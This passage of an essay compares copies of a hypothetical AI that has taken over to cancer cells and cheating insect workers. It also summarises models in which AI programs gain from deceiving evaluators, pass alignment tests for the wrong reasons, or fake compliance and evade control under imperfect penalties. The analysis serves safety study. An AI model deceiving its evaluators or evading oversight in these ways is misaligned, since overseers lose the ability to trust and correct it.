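Inside B, defectors gain on the other copies, which by itself would raise their overall share by 2.5 percentage points. But B shrinks while A grows, which lowers the share by 5 points, so the net effect is a fall of 2.5 points.

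Without A, B is the only group, so the covariance across groups is zero. Only selection within B remains, and it raises the defectors' share from 50% to 56% in a day.

Selection between groups gave bodies their safeguards against cheating cells. A singleton would have no rival groups, so it would have to design its own safeguards. Competition before the takeover might have favoured AIs whose copies stayed loyal, but there may have been few rounds of it.

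Selection within the group would not help maintain a singleton's safeguards either. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* gives the example of a "Frodo gene" that saves its species from extinction. The gene does not become more common, because the rescue helps those without it just as much. Similarly, a copy that spent its time hunting defectors would protect every other loyal copy but leave fewer copies of itself, unless the AI rewarded it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find the same problem in a model of AI lineages that depend on people. If helping people benefits every lineage equally but burdens only the one that helps, selection works against that lineage. Selection can favour helping if people preferentially restore the helpful systems after a failure and can identify them accurately enough.

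*The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) shows that natural selection reliably favours traits that benefit a group as a whole only when there is almost no selection among the group's members. Gardner's examples of what can bring this about are clonality, which removes the variation, and repression of competition, which stops members from gaining at one another's expense. These correspond to the two ways of making the selection term zero, and a singleton would have to build one or both on purpose.

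However, groups can form inside a single population. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, colonies arise without anyone defining them, and selection among colonies offsets the selection against altruists within them. Copies of an AI might likewise separate into clusters that compete for hardware. But such clusters would compete at spreading, which might have little to do with the original goal. As another designed safeguard, the AI could set up competing teams and restart the worst ones from the best. This would work only if the AI could tell which teams were serving its goal. *The role of the ecological scaffold* notes that selection on the reproduction of whole groups is often artificially imposed, as it was in the experiment with red and green bacteria that Rainey describes.

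### When copying errors overwhelm selection

Errors can also ruin a population in which no variant has an advantage. Suppose every inherited change makes a copy worse at spreading, and an unaltered copy leaves σ copies for every one that an altered copy leaves. If a fraction Q of new copies have no inherited errors, each unaltered copy leaves σQ unaltered ones in the time that an altered copy leaves one. Unaltered copies persist if σQ is greater than 1 but dwindle if it is less than 1, even though each still leaves more copies than an altered one does. Biologists call the boundary, Q = 1/σ, the error threshold, an idea that dates to the chemist Manfred Eigen's work in 1971.

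If unaltered copies spread twice as fast as altered ones, σ is 2 and the threshold is one half. Half the population remains unaltered in the long run if a quarter of new copies have errors, but no unaltered copies remain if half do. If errors strike each part of a file independently, the limit is about 0.69 errors per copy on average, so a file ten times longer must have a tenth of the error rate per bit. The derivation assumes that altered copies never change back and that they all spread at the same rate.

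One error in a billion copyings is far from this threshold. The threshold would matter for an AI whose copies changed through learning in almost every generation and passed on most of what they learned. The threshold also concerns a different danger from a takeover by defectors. Defectors spread faster than the original, so σ is below 1 and no copying accuracy can raise σQ above 1. More accurate copying delays the first defector but does not help the original compete with one that already exists.

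When errors are common, the fastest-replicating type may not be the most successful. Harris reviews a model in which fitness forms a smooth peak and mutations scatter offspring around their parent. If two traits vary and mutations are about as large as the peak is wide, a population's long-run growth rate is only 38% of its fittest member's. If mutations are a tenth of that size, it is 90%. A population on a broad peak can therefore outgrow one on a narrow peak twice as high, which biologists call "survival of the flattest". Experiments with viruses have confirmed the prediction. This suggests that an AI design that still works after many small changes might outlast a faster but more fragile one.

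Selection can also change the error rate. Most mutations that affect an organism are harmful, so a lineage that makes fewer of them has more descendants that function properly. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* models this with a rare variant that mutates less than the rest of an asexual population. If the other members produce 5% defective offspring per generation and the variant produces none, the variant has an advantage of roughly 5%. Some populations of self-copying programs have evolved a mutation rate of zero. Selection does not always lower the mutation rate, since a lineage with a high rate can spread along with a useful mutation it happens to produce.

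A singleton should not rely on this. Once harmful errors fall to one in a billion copyings, eliminating the rest gives an advantage of only one part in a billion, far too small for selection to act on in a population of a million. Errors also count as harmful here only if they reduce a copy's own spread. Selection would favour accurate copying among defectors too, and their goals would then be as hard to change as the original goal had been.

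### A theory of AIs that design their successors

The worked example assumes that nearly all copies are exact. Harris's theory, from April 2026, covers the opposite case, in which each AI designs its successors and may change almost everything about them. In his model, all possible programs form an endlessly branching tree, and each program has a fixed probability of producing each of its possible successors. Fitness is the computing power that a program's successors receive. People allocate this computing power in the model, whereas in a singleton the AI itself does.

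Harris first shows that fitness need not rise. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, fitness can fall to zero. Even a very fit program may leave no lasting lineage if its successors are poor designers.

The result changes if every program has at least some fixed chance, however small, of producing a "locked" copy, which has its parent's fitness and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges on the highest value any lineage can reach, and locked copies take over the population. This happens because a locked line always grows at its founder's rate, so the fittest locked lines outgrow everything less fit. Unlocked programs of similar fitness fall behind because they lose some of their offspring to locked lines in every generation.

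This proof requires both conditions. Without locking, a good design can disappear. Without an upper limit, a new unlocked program can be fit enough to outgrow every earlier locked line, while a large fraction of its own successors are useless.

The theorem guarantees only that the population will converge on what the allocator rewards. This does not ensure a stable singleton, even though a locked copy is similar to a master copy. Harris also points out that convergence does not prevent rare disasters. If one bad program can cause a catastrophe, it matters little that nearly all the others are close to the maximum.

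A second theorem deals with deception. Harris assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators, and that successors inherit the two independently. With locking and bounded fitness, both capability and deception then rise to their highest reachable levels. In the worked example, a defector needs only a 1% advantage in the number of copies made of it, which it might get by doing the same work as the others but exaggerating its results.

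The result depends on deceiving evaluators taking no effort away from a program's work. If it did, the fittest program might not be very deceptive. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective performance on well-defined tasks, which would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, though programs might still find ways to game the tasks. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, strategic behaviour, and the combining of parts from different programs, all of which would probably occur among copies of a single AI.

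### Selection by alignment tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026), from the same month, examines what happens when test scores determine which AIs have successors. Each model in the simulation holds a fixed number of "beliefs". Every belief has a true value, positive if it is good for the world and negative if it is bad, and a separate effect on the model's score in an alignment test, which is meant to measure how well the model's behaviour matches what the evaluators want. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but has a negative true value. Models with higher scores have more successors.

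The correlation between score and true value mattered most. In the simplest version, with no correlation, one belief in four was deceptive at the start, and selection raised the average share to 35%. With perfect correlation, no beliefs were deceptive. How strongly the score affected reproduction made little difference to the final result, because without new mutations selection could only act on existing beliefs.

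Mutation gave selection more variation to act on. Under strong selection, it raised the models' average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But their average true value was slightly negative, and it fell further as selection grew stronger.

Eicher then tried improving the tests. Gradually raising the correlation between score and value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no significant change in scores. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

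The percentages are a poor guide to real AI because they depend on an invented distribution of beliefs and assume that beliefs act independently and that no model can detect when it is being tested. The general result is more credible because it requires only that models can pass the test for the wrong reasons and that differences in how well they pass it are inherited. A singleton might understand its own copies far better than people understand today's models, which would raise the correlation, but unless the correlation became perfect, selection could still favor copies that pass for the wrong reasons.

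Harsher penalties would not necessarily close the gap. In Lo and Zhao's model, real compliance is the best strategy only when penalties fall within a certain range. Below that range, self-serving behaviour does better, and above it, if the evaluation is imperfect, faking compliance or evading control does better than complying. A singleton that shut down every copy it suspected would keep b low for the defectors it could recognise, but it would also increase the advantage of any it could not.

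## How bodies suppress cheating cells, and how often they fail

A human body contains roughly 30 trillion cells, all descended from one fertilised egg, and its cells divide about 10 quadrillion times over a lifetime. An AI that replaced a trillion copies every day would take 27 years to make that many copies. Most people never develop cancer, so a very large population of near-identical copies can suppress cheats for decades.

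### From one mutation to a tumour

Stem cells in the lining of the colon divide throughout life to replace lost cells. Occasionally, a mutation in one of them disables a gene that normally restrains division. Both daughter cells inherit the mutation and divide slightly more often than their neighbours. Lewontin's three conditions now hold, and the mutant lineage, or clone, grows.

One such mutation rarely causes cancer. Most cancers need several "driver" mutations in the same cell, and each further driver becomes more likely as the mutant cell multiplies into a clone. If a second driver arises in one cell division in a million, a single mutant cell will probably never acquire it, but a clone of a million cells will acquire it about once each time they all divide. The cell with two drivers then starts a faster-growing clone inside the first, and the process repeats.

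Cumulative selection makes multiple brakes less effective than they appear. A cell that loses one brake may already divide a little faster, unlike the imagined robot with several brakes, so selection multiplies the cells that are partway to cancer.

Later mutations damage other kinds of cooperation. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes how cells in healthy tissue limit their own division, die when they should, do specialised work, share resources and maintain their surroundings. Tumour cells may stop doing any of these. Some attract extra blood vessels and so take more than their share of oxygen, and some dissolve the material around them and invade other tissues. The paper calls all of this cheating, though the cells have no strategy.

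### Preventing variants

A body that grows from a single cell starts without the genetic differences that built up among its parent's cells. If an animal with a cheating mutation in 1% of its cells reproduced by shedding random clumps of 1,000 cells, practically every offspring would start with about ten mutant cells. If it reproduced through single cells, 99% of its offspring would have none, and 1% would consist entirely of mutant cells. The fully mutant offspring would probably develop badly and die, so the single-cell bottleneck also exposes the mutation to selection among bodies. Some slime moulds have no such bottleneck. Cells from different lineages gather to form one body, and some lineages produce more than their share of the spores.

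Mutations arise from the first cell division onward, and DNA repair keeps their number down. The enzyme that copies DNA inserts about one wrong letter in 100,000, which would mean some 60,000 mistakes each time a human cell copied its 6 billion letters. The enzyme also proofreads, removing most wrong letters right after adding them, which lowers the error rate to about one in 10 million. A separate system, mismatch repair, then checks the new strand and lowers the error rate to about one in a billion, or about six mistakes per division.

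People with Lynch syndrome show how much the last step matters. They inherit one faulty copy of a mismatch-repair gene, and any cell that loses the working copy starts to mutate much faster. Those with a fault in one of these genes, MLH1, have roughly a 50% chance of colorectal cancer by age 75, compared with a lifetime risk of about 4% in the general population.

Accurate copying does not prevent all mutations, because DNA also changes between divisions as its letters decay or react with oxygen. Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2022), in *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals*, point out that how often cells divide is not the main reason some human tissues mutate faster than others. Cells have other systems that repair this damage, but a cell copies any mutation they miss along with the rest of its DNA.

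### Limiting the growth of mutant lineages

Programmed cell death removes damaged cells before they can multiply. In humans it depends heavily on a protein called p53, which responds to DNA damage by stopping the cell from dividing or making it destroy itself. Because this safeguard sits inside the cell it has to stop, a mutation there can disable it. According to *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology*, more than half of all cancers have mutations in TP53, the gene for p53. People who inherit one faulty copy of the gene usually develop cancer, often when young. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* reports that their cells are less likely than other people's to die after DNA damage.

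Most human cells can also divide only a limited number of times. Telomeres, the protective caps on their chromosomes, shorten at each division, and after about 50 divisions in the laboratory the cells stop. This limit can restrain a tumour even though 50 doublings would turn one cell into a quadrillion, far more than a body contains. A cell in an adult has already used many of its divisions, and a tumour loses many cells as it grows, so it needs more rounds of division than its size suggests. Most cancers get past the limit by switching on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the caps.

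Tissue structure confines the lineages that do grow. The lining of the colon consists of millions of tiny pits called crypts, each with a few stem cells at the bottom. Their descendants move up the walls, and within days the gut sheds them. A mutation in one of these short-lived cells is usually lost with it. A mutation in a stem cell can spread through the crypt, but the crypt's walls make it hard for the mutation to spread further.

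Such takeovers are routine. Cagan and colleagues confirmed in 16 mammal species that all the cells in a crypt descend from one recent stem cell, whose lineage replaced the others, usually by chance. The takeovers do little harm because each is confined to one crypt. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that if crypts compete as units, selection acts on a population that is several orders of magnitude smaller and has longer generations. However, a crypt can split in two, and some mutations make it split more often.

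The immune system is the only one of these safeguards that works by inspection. Immune cells move through the body and kill cells that display abnormal proteins. People who take drugs to suppress their immune system after an organ transplant have about twice the usual risk of cancer, although part of the increase comes from viruses that the immune system would otherwise control. Inspection favours tumour cells that display fewer abnormal proteins, as in the earlier calculation where a few defectors could pass inspection. The inflammation caused by an immune response can also help some tumours grow.

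### Blocking inheritance

Even a mutation that gets past every other safeguard normally dies with the body. In humans and most other familiar animals, a small group of cells separates from the rest early in development, and only their descendants become eggs or sperm. This germline segregation keeps a mutation in the skin or colon from reaching the next generation, however well it spreads, although the person may still die of cancer.

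Evolution has also protected the germline from mutation better than the rest of the body. Cagan and colleagues estimate that mutation rates in the rest of the human body are 10 to 20 times those in the germline. *Somatic mutations and genome mosaicism in aging and disease* explains the difference by noting that the body's other cells are needed for only one lifetime, while errors in the germline can build up over generations.

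Plants do not set aside a germline so early, and the stem cells at a growing tip can produce both stems and flowers. Aktipis and colleagues describe crested cacti, whose stems grow into broad, disorganised fans. Mutation is one suspected cause, partly because many crested cacti have crested offspring.

Some cancers also escape the body by spreading to other animals. In dogs, a tumour that spreads during mating has survived for thousands of years after the dog in which it began died. Tasmanian devils pass on facial tumours by biting each other, and some clams and mussels catch cancer cells from seawater. In soft-shell clams, Aktipis and colleagues report, a cancer of the blood cells can affect up to 95% of some populations. Unlike in cancers caused by viruses, the tumour cells themselves move between animals, so they descend from the first animal that had the cancer rather than from their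 current host.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) treats these tumours as independent evolving populations that began inside another organism. They had to escape the immune system twice, first as abnormal cells and then as foreign ones, which helps explain why biologists know of so few. But they show that a cheating lineage can survive the death of the body it began in. A defector among an AI's copies might likewise outlast the singleton if it could run without the other copies.

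### How often the safeguards fail

About one person in five worldwide develops cancer, and in the United States about two in five do. Although this is a high risk for a person, the chance that any one cell starts a cancer is tiny, because each case comes from one successful lineage among quadrillions of cell divisions. Most cases occur after the usual age of having children. A mutation that prevents cancer at 80 hardly increases a person's number of descendants, so selection has done little to preserve such mutations. To last indefinitely, an AI would need safeguards that did not weaken with age.

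Smaller failures are much more common. In middle-aged and older people, cells with mutations in a gene called NOTCH1 make up between 12% and 80% of the lining of the oesophagus. They have outgrown their neighbours, yet the lining still works. The same mutations are less common in cancers of the oesophagus than in the healthy lining, so these cells may even crowd out more dangerous ones. But Cagan and colleagues mention a possible link between mutant clones in the blood and heart disease. So a variant can take over much of a population without destroying the whole, and its spread is a poor measure of the harm it does.

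Zoo records show how much the failure rate varies between species. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) covers 110,148 adult mammals of 191 species, including 11,840 with post-mortem records. The share of deaths involving cancer ranged from zero in 47 species to 57% in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial, and exceeded 10% in 41 species. Many of the zeros probably reflect small samples, because cancer turned up in every species with more than 82 post-mortem records except the blackbuck, an antelope (196 records), and the Patagonian mara, a rodent (213 records). Zoos control their animals' diet, breeding and medical care, so these rates may not apply in the wild.

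### Peto's paradox

If every cell were equally likely to turn cancerous, large animals would get far more cancer than small ones. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet their cancer risk is not hugely greater. This mismatch is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who described it in the 1970s.

Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, gives a formula for the expected risk of one type of cancer, valid when the risk is small:

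p = C(ukT)ᴹ

Here C is the number of stem cells in the tissue, u is the chance of a given driver mutation per division, k is the number of divisions a year, T is the number of years, and M is the number of drivers required. The chance that a particular stem cell acquires one driver is about ukT, so the chance that it acquires all M is that number raised to the power M. If M is 4, doubling the number of cells doubles the risk, but doubling the number of years multiplies it by 16.

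Nunney applies the formula to the elephant, whose distant ancestor was probably about the size of a rock hyrax, a 3 kg relative. He chooses mutation rates that give the hyrax a 0.1% risk of each cancer during its reproductive life. With the same defences, an elephant would on average develop about 1,700 separate colorectal cancers by the age of 65. To bring its risk back to 0.1%, it would need either more brakes, so that a cancer required more drivers, or a lower mutation rate.

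| Cancer | Drivers required in the hyrax | Extra drivers the elephant needs | Or reduction in its mutation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 4 | 3.6 | 36-fold |
| Oesophageal | 3 | 2.2 | 65-fold |
| Liver | 2 | 1.1 | 217-fold |

Disabling a tumour-suppressor gene usually takes two mutations, one in each copy, so about two extra genes would be enough even for colorectal cancer. Better accuracy is a less efficient remedy, especially where there are few brakes, because reducing u by some factor reduces the risk by that factor raised to the power M. The formula leaves out the growth of partly mutated clones, which would make each extra brake somewhat less effective.

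The observed increase in cancer with body size is so small that researchers disagree about whether it exists. Vincze and colleagues found that body mass explained less than 1% of the differences in cancer deaths between species. Butler, Baker and colleagues analysed 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (2025). They modelled the number of cancers directly instead of the proportion of animals with cancer, found that larger species do get more, and concluded that there was no paradox.

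Their critics accept that cancer risk may increase with body size. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that Peto never claimed that size made no difference, only that it made far less difference than the number of cells would predict. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, estimates that the risk in Butler and colleagues' results rises from about 2.5% to 7% as body mass increases about 3,000-fold. If risk rose in proportion to the number of cells, an animal 3,000 times heavier than one with a 2.5% risk would be practically certain to get cancer. The critics have the stronger argument, but the two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Butler and colleagues also conclude that large birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth.

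### How large and long-lived animals do it

Long-lived animals suppress cheating cells partly by having a lower mutation rate. Cagan and colleagues sequenced the DNA of 208 intestinal crypts from 56 animals, including mice, giraffes, tigers and humans. Mice gained 796 single-letter mutations per cell each year and humans 47. Lifespans differed 30-fold across the species and body masses 40,000-fold, but the total number of mutations per cell by the end of a typical lifespan differed only about threefold, from roughly 1,800 to 5,400.

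The mutation rate followed lifespan, not size. A giraffe weighs about 23,000 times as much as a naked mole-rat, but they live about equally long, and the giraffe gains 99 mutations a year while the mole-rat gains 93. Lower mutation rates therefore help explain how some animals live so long without cancer, but not how some grow so large without it. The pattern may not hold in every tissue. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* cites a study of blood stem cells in which humans had many more mutations at the end of life than mice did.

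Elephants are the best-known example of an extra safeguard. African elephants have 19 copies of the TP53 gene in addition to the usual one, and *TP53 copy number expansion* reports that these accumulated as the elephant's ancestors grew larger. After DNA damage, elephant cells destroy themselves more readily than human cells do. *How elephants beat cancer* reports that mouse cells also became more sensitive to damage when researchers added some of the elephant copies. *Risk Factors for Development of Canine and Human Osteosarcoma* cites post-mortem data on 644 captive elephants, about 5% of which died of cancer, compared with up to 25% of humans.

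Nunney doubts that selection for cancer resistance produced the 19 copies. The ancestral copy was broken before it began to multiply. It could code for only 157 of the protein's 390 building blocks, and 14 of today's copies code for 88 or fewer. The copies also accumulated at about the rate expected if they had no effect and spread by chance. Nunney allows that one or a few may have proved useful, which would fit the experiments on mouse cells. So the sensitivity of elephant cells is good evidence of a stronger safeguard, but the number of copies is not.

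Bowhead whales, which can live for more than 200 years, have no such extra copies. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) describes experiments by Firsanov and colleagues, who expected whale cells to need more mutations than human cells to turn cancerous, but found that they needed fewer. However, whale cells repaired broken DNA more often and more accurately, and whale tumours contained fewer mutations than human or mouse tumours. The whale seems to rely more on preventing mutations than on surviving them. This would be risky if its DNA repair failed, because fewer mutations are enough to turn a whale cell cancerous.

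There is evidence of a third method in rodents. Nunney cites a comparison of 15 species in which the larger ones suppressed telomerase more strongly, which limits how often their cells can divide. So different lineages of large animals have strengthened different safeguards.

### Safeguards that lag behind growth

These comparisons show that safeguards can keep pace with enormous increases in size, but not that growth itself produces them. Individuals of the same species share much the same defences, and the larger ones get more cancer, as Vincze and colleagues note of humans and dogs. Defences differ between species because animals that grew large without better defences died earlier and left fewer descendants.

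Evolving stronger cancer suppression takes time, and dogs may show what happens when body size increases too fast for it. Breeders created most modern European breeds, some of them very large, within the last 200 years. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* (da Silva, 2026) compared them with breeds more than 500 years old. Among modern breeds, the predicted share of deaths due to cancer rises from 17% at 10 kg to 29% at 50 kg. Among ancient breeds, the share appears to fall with size, as it would if they had had time to evolve stronger suppression, but this evidence is weak because only three ancient breeds had cancer data. The evidence is stronger that ancient breeds live about 1.3 years longer than modern breeds of the same weight and have smaller litters. The smaller litters may be a trade-off for better protection.

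Nunney explains the cancers of large dogs differently. Breeders usually choose parents while they are young, before most cancers appear, so selection may never have favoured better suppression. Da Silva replies that cancer already causes many deaths by the age of six. On either account, breeding increased the dogs' size faster than their defences against cancer improved. A singleton that expanded from a thousand copies to a trillion would face the same problem. Because it would have no rivals, selection among rivals could not improve its safeguards, and it would have to strengthen them itself before it grew.

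## How insect colonies suppress cheating workers

A body's cells carry nearly the same genes, so a healthy cell has nothing to gain, in evolutionary terms, by multiplying at the others' expense. The workers in an insect colony are related but have different genes, so selection can favour cheating even by normal workers. Yet in a honeybee colony of 30,000 to 40,000 workers, only three or four typically lay eggs that could become adults. An AI's copies would resemble cells when first made, but might come to resemble workers if their goals diverged.

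### Relatedness in a honeybee colony

A honeybee queen mates with 10 to 20 males. Her fertilised eggs become females, which have two sets of genes, and her unfertilised eggs become males, which have one. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs and so have sons.

Relatedness here means the chance that a gene in one individual is also in another because both got it from the same recent ancestor. A worker passes half its genes to a son, so its relatedness to its own son is 0.5. Its relatedness to the queen's son is 0.25, because the chance that the worker got a given gene from the queen is one half, and so is the chance that the queen passed the same gene to her son.

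A worker's relatedness to another worker's son depends on whether the two workers have the same father. A father has one set of genes and gives all of it to every daughter, so workers with the same father share the half of their genes that came from him and, on average, half of the rest, which makes their relatedness 0.75. Workers with different fathers have a relatedness of 0.25. If the queen mated with n males who fathered equal numbers of workers, the average relatedness between workers is 1/4 + 1/(2n), and a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is half of that.

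| Males the queen mated with | Own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

When a queen has mated with more than two males, a worker is most closely related to its own sons, but it is on average more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Selection can therefore favour workers that stop each other from reproducing, a behaviour biologists call worker policing. Christopher Starr proposed this in 1984, and Francis Ratnieks developed it into a genetic model in 1988.

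Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate what share of workers would lay eggs without policing. Each worker that lays leaves fewer to feed the young, so at some point another worker gains nothing by laying. In a large colony, that point comes when a fraction (1 − r)/(1 + r) of the workers are laying, where r is the average relatedness among workers. The fraction is 14% if the queen mated once, 33% if she mated twice and 54% if she mated with ten males. For exact clones, r is 1 and the fraction is zero, which is why cheating is harder to suppress in a colony than among the cloned cells of a body.

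### How workers remove each other's eggs

Ratnieks and Visscher tested the theory in 1989 by giving honeybee colonies a mixture of eggs from queens and workers. After 24 hours, 661 of the 1,461 queen-laid eggs remained, but only 9 of the 1,340 worker-laid ones.

The loss of more than half the queen's eggs probably overstates how often policing workers make mistakes, because the researchers had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports a later experiment that left the queen's eggs in place. Over two days, workers wrongly removed 9.6% of her eggs in cells for males and 4.1% of those in cells for workers. The queen refilled most of the empty cells. Bees can tolerate strict policing partly because an egg is easy to replace.

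Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured how often workers try to cheat by laying eggs. He used colonies in which most workers had a different form of an enzyme from the queen, which showed who had laid an egg. Workers had laid about 2.8% of the male eggs he collected at two-hour intervals, but only 0.3% of those he collected after a night. In a separate trial, half of the worker-laid eggs disappeared in about 27 minutes. From these results, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7% of male eggs, though the data fit anything from 4% to 14%. Only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son.

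Policing keeps successful cheating rare, but workers still attempt it. In honeybees, policing must happen within about three days of laying, because workers cannot tell other workers' offspring from the queen's once the eggs hatch.

### Policing and restraint across species

If policing makes laying eggs pointless, selection should also reduce the number of workers that try. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested this in nine species of wasp and the honeybee. They measured the effectiveness of policing by how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's. If workers' eggs survived a tenth as often, policing was 90% effective. They then compared this with the percentage of workers that had active ovaries. Five of the species show the pattern:

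| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72% | 9.2% | 20% |
| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers reproduced in species with more effective policing (correlation −0.94). This held after accounting for how closely related the species were to one another. More workers reproduced in species whose colony members were more closely related, the opposite of what would happen if family ties alone kept workers from laying eggs.

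Ten species is a small sample, and a correlation does not show causation. Colonies without a queen make the explanation more convincing. Policing stops in these colonies, and honeybee workers go from reproducing the least of the ten species to reproducing the most. Without policing, fewer workers reproduce in species whose workers are more closely related, as expected.

Policing can be effective without a central authority. In four of the ten species, including the honeybee, only workers police, and these species have the four highest scores, all 98% or more. In the other six, the queen does some or all of the policing, and scores range from 41% to 94%. Colony size may explain part of the difference, since policing by queens is most common in small colonies.

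If most workers' eggs die, workers that spend less effort on laying leave more copies of their genes through the queen's offspring, so restraint evolves over many generations without workers having to understand why. Ratnieks and Wenseleers also describe ant species in which nestmates attack laying workers until their ovaries shrink, and one in which workers hold down a challenger to the breeding female by its legs.

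### Control through food

Honeybees also control which larvae become queens. A female larva would often pass on more of its genes by becoming a queen, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about half of all female larvae would do so if they could choose. Only about one in 10,000 does, because the adult workers control the food and give larvae in ordinary cells too little to develop into queens.

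In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, adults cannot keep a larva from becoming a queen by limiting its food, because queens are no larger than workers and grow in identical sealed cells. Up to 20% of females become queens, far more than the colony can use, and workers kill the extra ones. The colony survives, but it wastes the food and labour spent rearing the surplus queens, so finding and killing cheats later uses more resources than withholding what they need to develop.

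This control can also fail. In some other stingless bees, a few larvae in worker-sized cells develop into miniature queens that can head a colony.

### What motivates the police

Biologists disagree about how much relatedness explains policing. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, noted that policing may also benefit the colony because workers busy laying eggs do less work for it. They compared 50 species and found no effect of relatedness on the proportion of males that were workers' sons. Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite a larger comparison that did find an effect. Workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of adult males in species whose workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to each other's, compared with 14% in species where the reverse is true.

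Relatedness cannot fully explain policing, because workers also police in some species whose queens mate only once, such as the European hornet. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* found that workers of the Florida carpenter ant tolerate each other's eggs in young colonies but destroy them in large ones, although relatedness stays the same. Unlike the fast-growing dog breeds, these ants increase their protection as the colony grows, but only because they had already evolved the ability to do so.

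Under either explanation, policing benefits the genes of the workers that do it, so they avoid the problem of a loyal AI copy that leaves fewer copies of itself because it hunts defectors. Workers that police can still cheat, and in some species those that destroy others' eggs also lay their own. Exact copies of an AI would have no preference based on relatedness, so any policing among them would have to come from their shared goal or from rewards that the AI set up.

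### The Cape honeybee

In most honeybees, a worker that evades policing has only sons, which cannot lay eggs, so cheats do not produce more cheats inside the colony. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a subspecies from the far south of South Africa, can produce daughters without fertilisation. Two nuclei fuse as the egg forms, giving it two sets of genes, and it develops into a female nearly identical to its mother. According to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*, this happens in more than 99% of the eggs of laying Cape workers, but in fewer than 1% in honeybees that normally produce males from unfertilised eggs.

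Cloning by workers also removes the genetic reason for policing. A worker is as closely related to another worker's clone as she is to that worker, so on average she is as closely related to the clones as to the queen's daughters. Cape honeybee colonies do police less than other honeybee colonies.

*Anniversary of a beekeeper's discovery of thelytoky in Cape honey bees* (Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues, 2022) recounts a case that the beekeeper George William Onions described in 1912. Dark workers had entered his imported Italian colonies and laid eggs alongside the queen. Their daughters did not forage, build comb or care for the young, and soon laid eggs too. Eventually the queen died and the colony collapsed.

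A zone of hybrid bees separated the Cape honeybee from its northern neighbour, the savannah honeybee, until beekeepers moved Cape colonies across it in 1990. By one estimate, South African beekeepers had lost 50,000 to 100,000 colonies by 1993. Martin, Beekman and colleagues (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, report that the parasitic Cape workers all descend from a single worker. They conclude that the lineage succeeded because its workers can lay eggs even when the host colony has a queen, and because the host's workers do not destroy those eggs.

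The parasites' eggs probably survive because of mimicry. The parasites produce several of the scents that normally mark a queen, and their eggs may carry a chemical imitation of the queen's signal. Host workers would benefit from destroying the eggs of unrelated invaders, but they can act only on the signals they detect. If a lineage produces the right signals, workers care for its eggs as they do for the queen's. The colony then raises the parasites, which move to other colonies when it fails.

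Oldroyd (2002), in *The Cape honeybee*, called the bee's clones a social cancer. He later told Science Times (2021) that the clones, like the cells in a tumour, do not need to be healthy as long as there are enough of them to exploit the host.

Selection probably helped make the Cape workers such effective parasites. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* reports that Cape workers differ genetically in how well they dominate reproduction, so selection would have favoured the most dominant invaders. Descendants of that one worker have spread over about 275,000 square kilometres. *A single honeybee has cloned itself hundreds of millions of times* reports that Cape workers largely avoid the reshuffling of genes that usually accompanies egg production. This reshuffling can be lethal in bees that reproduce without mating, so its near absence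 fits the earlier prediction that selection can favour accurate copying among defectors too.

Some earlier studies attributed workers' production of daughters to a single gene, while the 2016 genome study linked several regions to social parasitism. Mumoki and colleagues say the evidence conflicts on what switches workers from producing sons to producing daughters.

Beekeepers helped the parasite spread by carrying hives around the country to pollinate crops, and those who moved their hives most lost more colonies. Mumoki and colleagues recommend using only locally caught bees and moving them less, so keeping colonies apart may stop cheats that policing doesn't. The case also resembles a transmissible cancer more than ordinary cheating, since the lineage spread among colonies of another subspecies.

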